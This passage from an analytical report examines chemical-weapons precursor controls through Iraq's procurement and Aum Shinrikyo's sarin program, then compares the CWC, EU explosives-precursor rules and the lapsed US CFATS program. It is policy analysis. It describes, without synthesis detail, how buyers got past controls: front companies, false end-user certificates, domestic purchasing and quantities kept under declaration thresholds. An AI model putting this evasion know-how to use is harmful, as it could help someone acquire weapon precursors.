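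The 5 percent is an average over the whole program, so it could hide a late improvement. If Iraq made no precursors at home until the last few years before 1991, and used half of its total in those years, domestic production would have supplied a tenth of what it used in that period. That would be real progress but still a small share. The figure also depends on incomplete records. The British Iraq Inquiry, which examined the decision to invade in 2003, notes that neither Iraq nor its former suppliers had provided enough evidence of precursor purchases for inspectors to verify how many chemical munitions Iraq acquired and used before 1988. It also mentions a "material balance" of around 4,000 tons of key precursors, in a passage on what the inspectors could not account for. That is more than all the thiodiglycol Iraq declared importing in the 1980s.

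UNMOVIC doesn't explain why the share of precursors Iraq made itself stayed so low, but its account of the trade suggests some reasons. Iraq had little need to wait for a new factory as long as brokers could deliver hundreds of tons a year. A precursor factory would still have left Iraq dependent on foreign suppliers because, like its other chemical plants, it would have needed imported equipment, which Iraq was running short of. Iraq also had limited time, since the embargo began little more than six years after the first licences.

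The controls seem mostly to have forced Iraq to find new sellers. If they had forced it to produce at home, the import share ought to be much lower than 95 percent.

### Notification and inspection

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. In 1991 the Council spelled out the ban on weapons and related materials by resolution, and the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, began to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile sites. UNSCOM and its successor, UNMOVIC, could trace a shipment to the site where Iraq meant to use it.

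The Council expected Iraq to trade normally again one day and wanted a way to monitor its imports when that happened, so in 1996 it approved a notification system. Both Iraq and the supplier's government had to notify the UN before any listed dual-use item was shipped to Iraq. Inspectors could check the goods at the border, in storage and at the final user's site, and compare what they found with the declarations Iraq filed every six months. The system did not replace export licences, but it gave the UN two separate reports of each sale and let inspectors check claims about the end user by visiting the site.

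UNMOVIC reports that there was no evidence between 1996 and the end of 1998 that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a banned program. This finding covers only declared imports, and inspectors also came across listed goods that Iraqi facilities had obtained outside the system. Iraq said these came from the "local market", by which it meant private trading companies with foreign contacts.

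This kind of buying became dominant after the inspectors left in December 1998. Supplier governments kept notifying the UN of exports, but Iraq stopped sending its own reports until shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002. In the meantime, it rebuilt its purchasing network and imported at least 380 missile engines through state and private trading companies. UNMOVIC concluded that the monitoring system had worked efficiently but became less effective once on-site inspections stopped. UNMOVIC had helped run that system, but the missile engine imports support its conclusion that monitoring was less effective without inspections.

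The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that Iraq's illicit procurement system had brought in precursors in bulk. It did find documents showing that the system had brought in dual-use laboratory equipment and chemicals. UNMOVIC also found that Iraq had bought dual-use chemicals and equipment between 1999 and 2002, but had no evidence that Iraq used them for weapons.

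Iraq could still smuggle goods. The Iraq Survey Group describes false end-user certificates from the Syrian defence ministry, cargoes that crossed Syria and Yemen, and a Polish front company whose middlemen collected missile engines from scrapyards. An Indian company kept selling to Iraq while its own government was investigating it. The Group blamed lax export controls and poor supervision in the supplier countries, among other things. Some of the trade was in industrial chemicals. A senior Iraqi official told the Group about a secret agreement to bring nitric acid, for use in missile propellant, from Egypt through Syria, although the Group could not establish how many tons arrived. Iraq evidently had routes for bulk chemicals, so the lack of precursor shipments needs another explanation.

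### War, sanctions and inspectors

The simplest explanation is that Iraq no longer had much use for precursors. According to the Iraq Inquiry, almost all of its production equipment had been lost in the 1991 war or destroyed under UN supervision. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it after sanctions ended. A government with no working plant and a reason to wait would not buy precursors in bulk, even if every supplier were willing to sell them.

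Each of these conditions depended on the others. The inspectors could destroy equipment only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. Sanctions held back the civilian chemical industry, which had still not fully recovered by 2003. Saddam also had a motive to postpone new production because he hoped to get the sanctions lifted. Import monitoring was in place at the same time, and no evidence separates its effect from those of the other conditions.

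The years from 1999 to 2002 allow a partial comparison, because the inspectors had left but the sanctions remained. Missile imports grew, but no one has found that bulk precursor imports resumed. This suggests that something other than inspectors was holding the chemical program back, possibly the loss of its plants, the sanctions or Saddam's own priorities. The missile imports also show that import controls, without inspectors to visit the buyer, did not stop a determined effort to buy missile parts.

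The 1980s are a better test of licensing on its own, because Iraq had working plants, credit and a war to supply, and no inspectors were in the country. The controls may have deprived Iraq of half a year's supply of one important precursor and caused shortages of others, but a single broker could still deliver more than a thousand tons of precursors.

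## How did Aum Shinrikyo get its materials, and what held it back?

Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through companies it owned in Japan, so export controls did not apply, and the domestic rules that did apply dealt with other dangers. Its sarin attacks still killed far fewer people than its leaders were prepared to kill, apparently because its weapons worked badly and it kept interrupting the work for fear of the police.

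### Money, scientists and sarin

Shoko Asahara founded the group as a yoga circle in 1984, and it became a legally recognised religious corporation in 1989, according to the Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *About Aum Shinrikyo*. In 1990 the sect ran 25 candidates for the lower house of parliament, and all lost. The police consider that defeat one of the things that radicalised the sect, though members had already murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed it, and his wife and son in November 1989.

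By 1995 the sect had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff estimated that the sect had three times as many members in Russia as in Japan, which would put the Japanese membership at 15,000 or fewer. It recruited scientists in both countries, and some of its chemists had advanced degrees. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) calls what they built remarkable, because making nerve agent on that scale would ordinarily take state backing.

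Asahara told senior members to develop sarin in 1993, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack*. In March 1994 the sect tried to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious group, but contaminated only its own attackers (Zanders 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). On 27 June it released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, targeting three judges whom it expected to rule against it in a land dispute. The judges survived, but eight other people died, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. Accounts from the 1990s put the deaths at seven. Counts of the injured range from 140, in the criminal trials, to about 600, in Zanders's article.

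On 20 March 1995, five Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). In the week of the attack, the Los Angeles Times' *Leaflets Threaten More Gas Attacks in Tokyo* (1995) reported 10 deaths. Later articles gave 12, and Japanese officials gave 13 for many years. The fourteenth victim died in March 2020, after 25 years of illness. Many of the injured had mild symptoms. The National Academies cite a count of 3,227 people who went to Tokyo hospitals, which admitted 493.

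### Orders that never crossed a border

When Asahara gave his order in 1993, export controls on precursors were stricter than they had ever been. Two years earlier, the members of the Australia Group, including Japan, had agreed to require a licence to export any of the 50 listed precursors to any destination. But a Japanese supplier needed no export licence to send these chemicals to a company in Yamanashi, the prefecture near Mount Fuji where the sect had its main compound. Because the buyer, seller and laboratory were all in Japan, neither customs nor export licensing officials checked the sales.

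Aum Shinrikyo's orders looked commercial because they came from companies. The sect bought ingredients through several shell companies in the chemical business, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001). One company executive who bought chemicals needed for sarin had registered his home at the sect's compound and his firm in Matsumoto, according to police statements that the Los Angeles Times (1995) relayed from a Japanese newspaper.

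Anyone who looked up that executive's address could have connected him with the sect, but a supplier had little reason to check on a routine domestic order. Before the attacks, it might also have seen nothing wrong with a customer who belonged to a legally recognised religion. Aum needed only a company name to place orders, whereas Iraq had needed brokers in third countries because orders in its own name would have required a licence.

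The chemicals also had civilian uses the sect could cite. After the subway attack, Asahara told the broadcaster NHK that the chemicals police had found had nothing to do with nerve gas, and that potters used one of them. Potters do use it, but that was a poor explanation for the stockpile. In the first three days of raids, police confiscated several hundred tons of chemicals, including ingredients for dynamite. The total doesn't show how much was for nerve agents, but it suggests that a private group could accumulate industrial quantities without any supplier or official stopping it.

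Some of the sect's other purchases crossed borders, so export controls could in principle have caught them. It smuggled in a Russian helicopter through an Austrian trading company, a third-country route like those Iraq had used. A network of contacts in the United States also helped it acquire high-tech equipment. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations complained that the full extent of the American purchases was still unknown.

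### What Japanese law asked of a buyer

Japan regulated domestic sales of dangerous chemicals, mainly through the Poisonous and Deleterious Substances Control Act (1950), whose stated purpose is to control them on public health grounds. The Act lists "poisonous" and "deleterious" substances, and anyone who makes or imports a listed substance for sale, or who sells it, must register. It has tighter rules for a short list of "specified poisons", which may be made only by registered manufacturers or by researchers with a permit from the prefectural governor.

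For the rest, the ban on unregistered manufacture covers substances made "for sale or transfer", so it would not have applied to a group that made a listed poison only for its own use. The published text includes later amendments, and the 1994 wording may have differed in places, but the purpose clause shows the general aim. The act regulated a trade to protect the public from dangerous products, and it barely addressed customers who meant to make a weapon.

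By 1977, Japan already required sellers to follow certain procedures when they transferred a listed substance. That year, after a series of cyanide incidents, the Ministry of Health and Welfare sent prefectural governors a notice, *On the Storage and Management of Poisonous and Deleterious Substances* (1977). The ministry wanted suppliers to lock up their stocks, count them regularly and report thefts to the police, and it reminded them to follow the transfer rules. These measures are sensible protection against a poisoner who steals a bottle or buys one over the counter, but a company that orders in bulk and pays its bills poses a different problem.

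Judging from the current form in Kagawa Prefecture's *To Everyone Who Handles Poisonous and Deleterious Substances*, the record a buyer signs lists the substance's name and quantity, the date, and the buyer's name, occupation, address and seal. The form has no space for the intended use or how long the supply should last, the questions that made the British end-user certificate useful. If the form was similar in the early 1990s, a front company's executive could have filled it in truthfully. The record would still have helped detectives later, because it linked a named person to a quantity and a date.

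The Los Angeles Times' *Cult May Have Produced Drug, Sold It to Gang* (1995) reported that police suspected the sect of also making methamphetamine and selling it to organised crime, which the sect denied. According to the article, Japan had signed the 1988 Vienna Convention on illicit drug trafficking, which requires strict record-keeping and background checks on buyers of restricted chemicals, and the sect's stockpile raised the question of whether anyone had made these checks. The newspaper's sources doubted that Japanese firms had checked the front companies or that government agents had monitored the sales, but they offered no proof. The treaty would have covered only the chemicals on its own list, which governments had drawn up with drug laboratories in mind.

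Japan had no law against making a chemical weapon until parliament passed the Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances (1995), after the subway attack. Before then, the sect could hold the ingredients and build a plant, and the police would have needed some other offence to charge it with.

### Making it rather than buying it

Nobody sells sarin, so a group that wants it must get it from a willing state or make it. Aum Shinrikyo chose to start early in the production process, buying ordinary industrial goods and carrying out in its own buildings the steps that a control list is supposed to catch. Iraq instead imported nearly all its precursors, so its suppliers' governments could still restrict its supply.

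There is little evidence that precursor controls pushed Aum into this strategy. Zanders describes a group that wanted to be self-sufficient in everything. It set up its own production line for a Russian assault rifle, although it had a large following in Russia and could probably have bought the rifles on the black market there. Aum would therefore very likely have chosen to make its own chemicals too, whether or not their export was controlled.

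The strategy was hard to staff. A government can hire a foreign specialist for six months to solve a problem and then send him home. Zanders points out that a terrorist group must work in total secrecy on someone else's territory, so it has to recruit the specialist and convince him of its cause. He thought that only a tightly run group with a uniform ideology could set up large-scale production this way, and that religious sects were the most likely candidates. Aum could do it because it had been recruiting science graduates for years and its members lived apart from everyone else.

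In-house production also changed who could notice the work. A group that buys common goods avoids licensing officers and customs, but it then has to run a chemical plant for months near neighbours, who may notice smells and leaks. The first physical evidence against Aum came from beside its compound.

### Receipts, fumes and a soil sample

Neighbours, journalists, parents of under-age members and members who had fled complained about the sect for years before it used sarin. There were also indications that it was involved in murders, but the police brought no prosecution that stopped it. According to the National Academies, its buying attracted no official attention before the Matsumoto attack.

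After Matsumoto the evidence accumulated quickly. Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau and was the most senior official on the investigation, set out the sequence in a 2025 book based on the agency's records. The following dates come mainly from a review of it, nippon.com's *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*

| When | What the police learned | What they did |
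|---|---|---|
| Early August 1994 | A buyer linked to the sect had bought chemicals usable for sarin, and a judge in a case about the sect was among the Matsumoto casualties | Nagano police reported both to the national agency |
| About the same time | A sect newsletter had mentioned sarin before the Matsumoto attack | Kanagawa police, who were looking into the Sakamoto family's disappearance, found the reference |
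| End of September 1994 | Fumes had killed vegetation near the sect's site in Yamanashi | The national agency ordered soil samples on 7 October |
| 16 November 1994 | The soil contained sarin residue | Senior officials discussed a raid but set no date |
| 28 February 1995 | Members had kidnapped a notary office supervisor, Kiyoshi Kariya, in Tokyo | The police set a raid for 22 March |

Police found the buying record about six weeks after the attack. They probably could have found it earlier, since the companies were registered and the sales were invoiced, but no one had a reason to search for it until people had died. Even then, the Nagano police were slow to investigate the sect because their main suspect was a local resident. The record gave no warning of the attack, but it was useful as evidence because it let police connect the sect with the substance before they had any physical trace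 of production.

A purchase of dual-use chemicals is weak evidence on its own, and so is a complaint about dead plants or bad smells, since many factories smell bad. Together with the newsletter and the judge, they made innocent explanations hard to believe, and the soil result ruled most of those out. But the evidence was split among four police forces and a national agency. Kanagawa had the newsletter and heard about the fumes, Nagano had the purchases, the compound was in Yamanashi, and the Tokyo force, which had the best investigators, had no case.

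### Four months of waiting

The police had 124 days between the laboratory result and the subway attack. Kakimi gives several reasons for the delay, some better than others.

Officers would have been entering a building that might contain nerve gas, and the police needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency before they could try. They also had a problem of jurisdiction. The national agency wanted Tokyo's detectives to lead, but only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces could investigate the sect, because none of its known crimes had taken place in the capital. That changed when the sect kidnapped Kariya in Tokyo. He died in captivity. The police could act against the suspected nerve agent plant only after this kidnapping, which was the offence named on the search warrant.

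The legal obstacles are harder to assess. The National Academies say the police held back largely because the Religious Corporation Law barred investigation of a registered group's "activities or doctrine", and probably also because making chemical weapons was not a crime. The sect also sued readily, which may have made officials more careful. A report for Japan's Cabinet Office also says the sect's religious status weakened investigators' resolve. It adds that by the end of 1994 the police had six separate cases that might justify a search, but only a weak legal basis for searching every site at once.

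Police had acted against Aum before, even though it was a religious corporation. In October 1990 they searched its facilities and arrested members over breaches of a land-use law at Namino, a village in southern Japan, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice. After the subway attack, they detained members for trespassing, running red lights, riding stolen bicycles and, in at least one case, failing to return a library book. By early May 1995 more than 300 members were in custody. Public outrage made such arrests more acceptable than they would have been in November 1994, so they are not a fair test of what the police could have done earlier. But they do suggest that the lack of a chemical weapons law mattered less than the unwillingness to use existing laws.

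The delay led to at least one death outside Tokyo. In December 1994, Aum members killed a former follower in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent, and the police there did not recognise the cause of death.

On 1 January 1995 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun made the sarin suspicions public. Some police officials wanted to raid the sect immediately, but those who wanted more evidence prevailed. Meanwhile, Asahara ordered a senior member, Tomomasa Nakagawa, to get rid of everything connected with sarin. Members permanently stopped building the production plant and began to disguise it as a religious hall. The disposal continued until the end of February and covered the sect's nerve agents, its illegal drugs and the precursors for both.

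It was not complete. The sarin used on the subway came from precursor that the members had failed to destroy.

The nippon.com reviewer, who had covered the attacks as a reporter, wishes the police had raided the compound in November. The nerve agents were still there then, so a raid would have been more dangerous than the one in March but would also have achieved more. When the police searched the site on 22 March, two days after the attack, Aum had already spent two months cleaning it up.

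The sect knew the raid was coming. Kakimi reports that six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so one of them may have leaked the plan, but press coverage from January onwards would have been enough to alarm the sect. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent the raid. The threat of police action therefore led the sect to dismantle its own program in January, but also to carry out its worst attack in March.

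### Failures, accidents and interruptions

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, is the most detailed study of the sect's weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former members of the sect's leadership, as CNAS (2011) explained when it released the first edition. Such interviews are the best source on what went wrong inside a secret program, but these people were recalling events from many years earlier and had reasons to present themselves in a certain light.

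The study found that the sect had persistent trouble with dissemination, or getting an agent to its victims, especially in the biological program. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the report's launch, describes failed attempts to attack two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace with botulinum toxin. The chemical program did better, and Danzig concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorist groups, partly because the sect could find what it needed on the open market. This is bad news for precursor controls, because the program that succeeded was the one that depended most on purchased industrial goods.

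Aum had repeated accidents. Besides the attackers who contaminated themselves in March 1994, one member fell into a vat of botulinum toxin and nearly drowned. He showed no signs of illness afterwards, which suggests the toxin was of poor quality. The leak that contaminated the soil in Yamanashi was also an accident, and it gave the police their best evidence. An accident can therefore injure a secret producer's own people and also alert outsiders to the work.

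The sect's organisation also caused problems. Senior leaders ran the programs personally, even driving the trucks, which kept the secret within a small circle. But they also competed for Asahara's favour and exaggerated how well their projects were going.

Police pressure is the most surprising item on the list, because the study calls the pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax". But it also found that occasional police action led the sect to shelve its weapons programs several times. Danzig attributed this to paranoia. A group that expects the authorities to move against it soon will react to a land-use inquiry or a newspaper article as if a raid were imminent. The events of January 1995 fit this description closely, although a newspaper set off that panic while the police were still arguing.

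The effect only partly supports the case for light policing, because the sect resumed its work after earlier interruptions. Danzig was struck by how often it returned to projects that had failed. Pressure could also strengthen the sect's ambition. Japan's Ministry of Justice says the sect armed itself partly because it saw its 1990 election defeat and the Namino raid as persecution by the state.

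### How close did it come?

Seven months after the subway attack, the Senate staff reported that the sect was willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people to take power in Japan, that it had produced several chemical and biological weapons, and that it had infiltrated the police and the armed forces. American agencies had not been watching it. Hiromi Murakami, a researcher at the Economic Strategy Institute in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in 2001 that many more people would have died if the sect had been slightly more competent and Japan slightly less lucky.

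Zanders saw the same case mostly as a failure. He accepted that terrorists could acquire chemical weapons, since Aum had done so, but argued that they face "enormous obstacles" and will probably end up with something much inferior to a military weapon. He reasoned that a poorer group would do worse than Aum, which had more money, people and time than almost any other group could hope for.

The disagreement comes partly from the evidence each had. The Senate staff called their findings preliminary. Most of the Japanese trials were unfinished, and as far as they knew, no American official had questioned any of the defendants. They counted anthrax and botulism among the weapons the sect "had produced", but Danzig and his colleagues later learned from interviews that the biological program had never worked. The early alarm was exaggerated about biological weapons but has held up well on intent,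 since nobody has shown that Asahara wanted fewer victims than he could get.

The dispute over sarin is harder to settle. The often-quoted figure of 6.5 tons is an estimate of how much sarin could have been made from the ingredients police found. It assumes that the sect could have turned all of them into a usable weapon and delivered it, and the sect's record gives little support for either assumption. Zanders counted three releases of sarin within a year. The first failed completely, the second did not kill its intended targets, and the third, on a crowded underground railway, killed 13 people by the count he used in 1999. He attributed the modest results to high technical hurdles.

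But Zanders also blamed the sect's priorities. The chemical program had to share money and staff with work on rifles, a laser gun, a nuclear device and an earthquake machine. He thought a sect that concentrated on chemical and biological weapons might have achieved considerably more, but that Aum could not have limited itself to them, because it wanted to overthrow the government and gas alone would not achieve that. This explanation is less reassuring, because the obstacle came from one leader's taste for exotic weapons and another group might have narrower aims.

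The 14 deaths in the subway attack are also a poor guide to what a finished plant would have allowed, because the sect acted in a hurry with a fraction of its program. In January 1995 it stopped work on the plant and began to throw away its stocks. It used what was left in the March attack, which it mounted to head off a raid. It had also reportedly planned an attack for late 1995 using the Russian helicopter. Zanders could answer that the plant might never have worked, as most of the sect's projects did not, and nobody can now disprove that.

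Danzig's position is somewhere between the two. He compared the risk from violent cults to Russian roulette, where most of the chambers are empty. Most such groups will fail for the kinds of reasons Zanders describes. Aum also failed repeatedly, but it had enough money to keep trying and could reorder what it used up from a Japanese supplier.

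## Which controls reach purchases made inside a country?

Export controls apply at the border, so they did not cover the materials Aum Shinrikyo bought from Japanese suppliers. A government can reach such purchases by making it a crime to produce chemical weapons, which gives the police grounds to step in early. It can also require sellers to check their customers and report unusual orders, or require companies that hold dangerous chemicals to guard them. Nearly every country has now agreed by treaty to pass the criminal law. Rules for sellers and storage sites vary much more between countries, and the main American program expired in 2023.

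### Japan after the subway attack

Japan responded first with a criminal law, the sarin act, which parliament passed in April 1995, a month after the attack. It bans making, importing, holding or transferring sarin and similar agents. Parliament also passed a law that spring to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and Japan ratified the treaty in September, nineteen months before it came into force.

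The new offence under the 1995 act would have mattered in November 1994, when the police had proof of sarin in the soil near the sect's compound in Yamanashi but no law against making sarin. The residue would have been evidence of a serious crime in Yamanashi, and the local police could have opened their own case without waiting for the kidnapping in Tokyo. Fear of nerve gas and wariness of a registered religion might still have deterred them.

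A ban on sarin does little to stop purchases of its precursors, because it doesn't require suppliers of common industrial chemicals to ask what an order is for.

### What the treaty requires at home

The CWC bans chemicals by purpose as well as by list, so it covers even those not yet invented. The type and amount of a chemical that someone holds must both fit a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) explains. A firm that calls itself an ink maker but holds far more of a precursor than ink makers use could therefore be breaking the ban, even if it bought all of it openly.

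Most of the treaty binds governments, but Article VII requires each member state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do. National courts can then try individuals and companies for developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. Member states must also give each other legal help with such cases.

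Governments also have a broader duty to take the "necessary measures" to ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors are used only for lawful purposes, which can include controlling unlisted chemicals. The OPCW gives the example of chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's schedules because industry uses it so widely, although it has also been used as a weapon in recent years. But each government decides which measures are necessary, so some may closely supervise domestic sales of an unlisted chemical while others barely check them.

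The duties for scheduled chemicals are more exact. Governments collect information from the companies that make, process or use these chemicals and send declarations to the OPCW. Its inspectors then visit the plants to check that the declarations are accurate and complete. These routine visits are cooperative, and the inspectors do not act as investigators.

The treaty also has a tougher procedure, the challenge inspection. Any member state can request one at any place in another member state, declared or not, and the inspected state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can cancel a request it finds frivolous or abusive. Challenge inspections are useful when one government suspects another of breaking the treaty or of ignoring a violation on its territory. They would have added little in Yamanashi, where Japan's own police could enter the compound with a warrant.

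### The small secret producer

When the United States debated ratification, critics objected that a treaty designed for states and large plants could not detect a small secret producer. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee nevertheless recommended ratification in September 1996, subject to seven conditions and eleven declarations, and the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997.

The critics were right about declarations. A duty to declare usually starts at some yearly quantity, because regulators want to hear from factories and not from every workshop and school. If the limit is 100 tons, a plant that uses 1,000 tons has to declare, but a user of one ton does not and stays unknown to the inspectors. Regulators could lower the limit to one ton, but they would then get more forms from harmless small users and have less time to examine each. The limit is a small problem for detecting a program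 like Iraq's, which took more than a thousand tons of one precursor from a single broker, but a much bigger problem for detecting a group planning one attack.

A lower limit would not solve the whole problem, because a secret producer won't file a declaration however much it holds, and routine inspectors visit the sites that governments have told them about.

John Gee's 1996 commentary, *CBW Terrorism and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, offers the best available reply to the senators' objection. Gee was answering an article on chemical terrorism by Jonathan Tucker, not the senators, but his argument applies to both. He conceded that the treaty's drafters had not designed it to confront terrorism, and relied instead on the criminal laws that every member state has to pass. Once making a chemical weapon is an offence, he argued, the police can investigate and punish the work "at the earliest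 possible stage", before anyone releases an agent and even if the attempt to produce one fails.

Gee had inspected Iraqi chemical sites for the UN, and by 1996 he was in charge of verification at the body setting up the OPCW. He knew the subject well and also had a professional interest in defending the treaty.

His own forecast made the objection harder to answer. He regarded Aum, with its industrial plant, as an exception, and expected most terrorists to prefer a small production line that they would use once. Such a group would stay far below any declaration limit, so stopping it would depend almost entirely on criminal law.

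Even when the law gives the police a power, they need a reason to use it against a particular person. The Japanese police had plenty of reasons by November 1994, and Gee's argument applies well to that period. It is much weaker for the months before the first fatal sarin attack, in Matsumoto that June, when the sect was already buying chemicals and no official was looking at its orders. A criminal offence would have made no difference then unless somebody had told the police about the purchases.

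### Asking the buyer

The European Union has a system for producing such tips, though it was built for explosives rather than chemical weapons. Terrorists used homemade explosives in attacks from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019, often making them in improvised kitchen laboratories from easily available chemicals, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). Like the goods Aum bought, these chemicals, called explosives precursors, are hard to control because they are on ordinary sale and nearly everyone who buys them is harmless.

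The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) aims mainly to limit the public's access to explosives precursors and to ensure that companies throughout the supply chain report suspicious transactions. It replaced a weaker 2013 regulation and has applied since February 2021.

*Disturbios en Europa* (2026), a press release from the Spanish online laboratory supplier materialdelaboratorio.es, describes how the rules work for a retailer. Nine substances are restricted above a set concentration, and a private person may not buy, own or use them without a licence. For some of the nine, no private person can get a licence, because at those strengths the chemicals have no legitimate use outside a profession. Another nine, including the common solvent acetone, stay on open sale. Sellers must report any suspicious purchase within 24 hours to a national contact point, which in Spain is part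 of the interior ministry. A Spanish seller who breaks the rules can be fined up to 60,000 euros.

A ban on private buyers would not have stopped Aum, which bought through companies. When the buyer is a company, the important part of the regulation is the check it requires at the time of sale. The shop's founder, Gustavo Vázquez de Prada, says his staff establish who the customer is, what he does and what he needs the product for, and refuse the sale if something does not fit. Japan's transfer record, at least in its current form, covers the customer's identity and occupation but not the intended use.

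A front company can lie about its purpose, just as Iraq's fronts lied on end-user certificates. But it has to invent a use that fits its supposed trade and the size of the order, and convince someone who sells the product every day. A seller may notice that a supposed textile firm knows nothing about textiles, which an official reading a form would probably miss.

Suspicious-order reports also don't depend on quantity, so they can reach the small users whom declarations miss. They go to one office, so somebody is more likely to connect clues like those that Japan's police forces held separately in 1994. But they rely on a seller who notices the problem and is willing to lose the sale. Alcolac, for example, accepted an order ten times larger than any it had received before.

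### What the European rules have achieved

The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. The European Commission reviewed the 2013 regulation when it proposed the present one. It found that the amount of explosives precursors on sale to the public had fallen, and that member states had reported more suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209*, 2018). Criminals nevertheless continued to use the chemicals.

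The rise in reports is hard to interpret because it could mean that sellers became more alert or that more people were trying to buy the chemicals for bad reasons. The fall in public sales is a clearer result, but most of the lost sales would presumably have been to harmless customers.

The Commission published an evaluation of the current regulation in July 2026. According to materialdelaboratorio.es, it concluded that the rules had significantly restricted public access and improved the detection of threats. This second-hand summary comes from a company that sells the regulated products and used the evaluation to promote its own customer guide. The summary includes no count of reports, refused sales or prevented attacks.

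The same summary lists several weaknesses. Police still frequently dismantle illegal workshops, some with large amounts of regulated substances, so the chemicals still reach people who should not have them, although sellers' reports may have led to some of the discoveries. The regulation does not address the role of customs, so imported products probably get less scrutiny than those made in the EU. The Commission also cannot add a substance to the restricted list on its own authority when a new threat appears.

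Enforcement also differs from country to country. An EU regulation applies directly, but each member state has to name the inspectors and set the penalties. Bulgaria's government has approved a bill to do this, according to an undated article on the news site Novinata.bg. At least six kinds of public body would share the inspections, including the interior ministry and the consumer protection commission. The bill would also end a requirement for special labels on products that contain the chemicals, because the labels might show people what to buy.

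The regulation remains in force. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of an internal security strategy, the European Commission promised to propose a revision in 2026. In early November 2026 the Spanish shop was still calling for equivalent checks at customs, a faster way to extend the list and a duty on online platforms to verify buyers. This suggests that no revision had yet closed the gaps.

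European legislators are moving in the same direction on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. In November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament approved draft rules by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*. Current rules focus on companies that trade across the EU's external border. Under the draft, suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register above certain quantities even if they sold only domestically. Online marketplaces would have to check a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing. The committees also want companies to report suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors, which would partly make up for how slowly official lists grow. Parliament still has to negotiate the text with the EU's governments.

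### Guarding the sites

The United States chose to protect the places that hold dangerous chemicals through its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007. Any business or person holding more than a set quantity of any of over 300 chemicals had to report it through an online survey, according to HS Today's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The government then decided which sites were high-risk.

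GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit, reports that about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 US chemical facilities, or 7 percent, were classed as high-risk by 2023. The classification depended mainly on how much of a chemical a site held and at what concentration. A high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

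The sites also had to screen staff, and visitors who wanted to enter restricted areas alone, against the government's terrorist watchlist. The program screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, roughly one in 38,000. Screening cost the government about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or around $300,000 per match, excluding the companies' own spending. These figures don't settle whether the program was good value, because being on a watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and nobody knows how many people with bad intentions stayed away because they expected a check.

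CFATS was designed to stop outsiders from stealing or releasing chemicals, and employees from helping them. It offered much less protection against an owner who intended to misuse the chemicals. Aum's companies might have held enough chemicals to fall under such a rule, but they would have had to report their own holdings. A watchlist check would have found Aum's members only if they were already on the list, and American agencies were not watching the sect before 1995.

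Congress let the program expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but the Senate left for its summer break without acting. The program has not returned, largely because one senator objected, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

Four months after the lapse, Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks* reported estimates from CISA, the federal agency that ran CFATS, that about 200 new facilities had probably acquired dangerous chemicals and some 36,000 workers had gone without screening. These are counts of missed checks and give little evidence of whether the danger had grown. CISA was also asking Congress to restore the program at the time.

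GAO found that three years later, CISA still had not assessed how ending the program had affected security. Such a study would now be difficult because CISA no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO's auditors could readily review, and the auditors judged the data too unreliable to use.

CISA still offers voluntary help, including training and written guidance, but it has cut most on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to screen their workers voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, rejected the recommendation, noting that it no longer had the legal framework under which CFATS had operated.

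### What buyers and sellers pay

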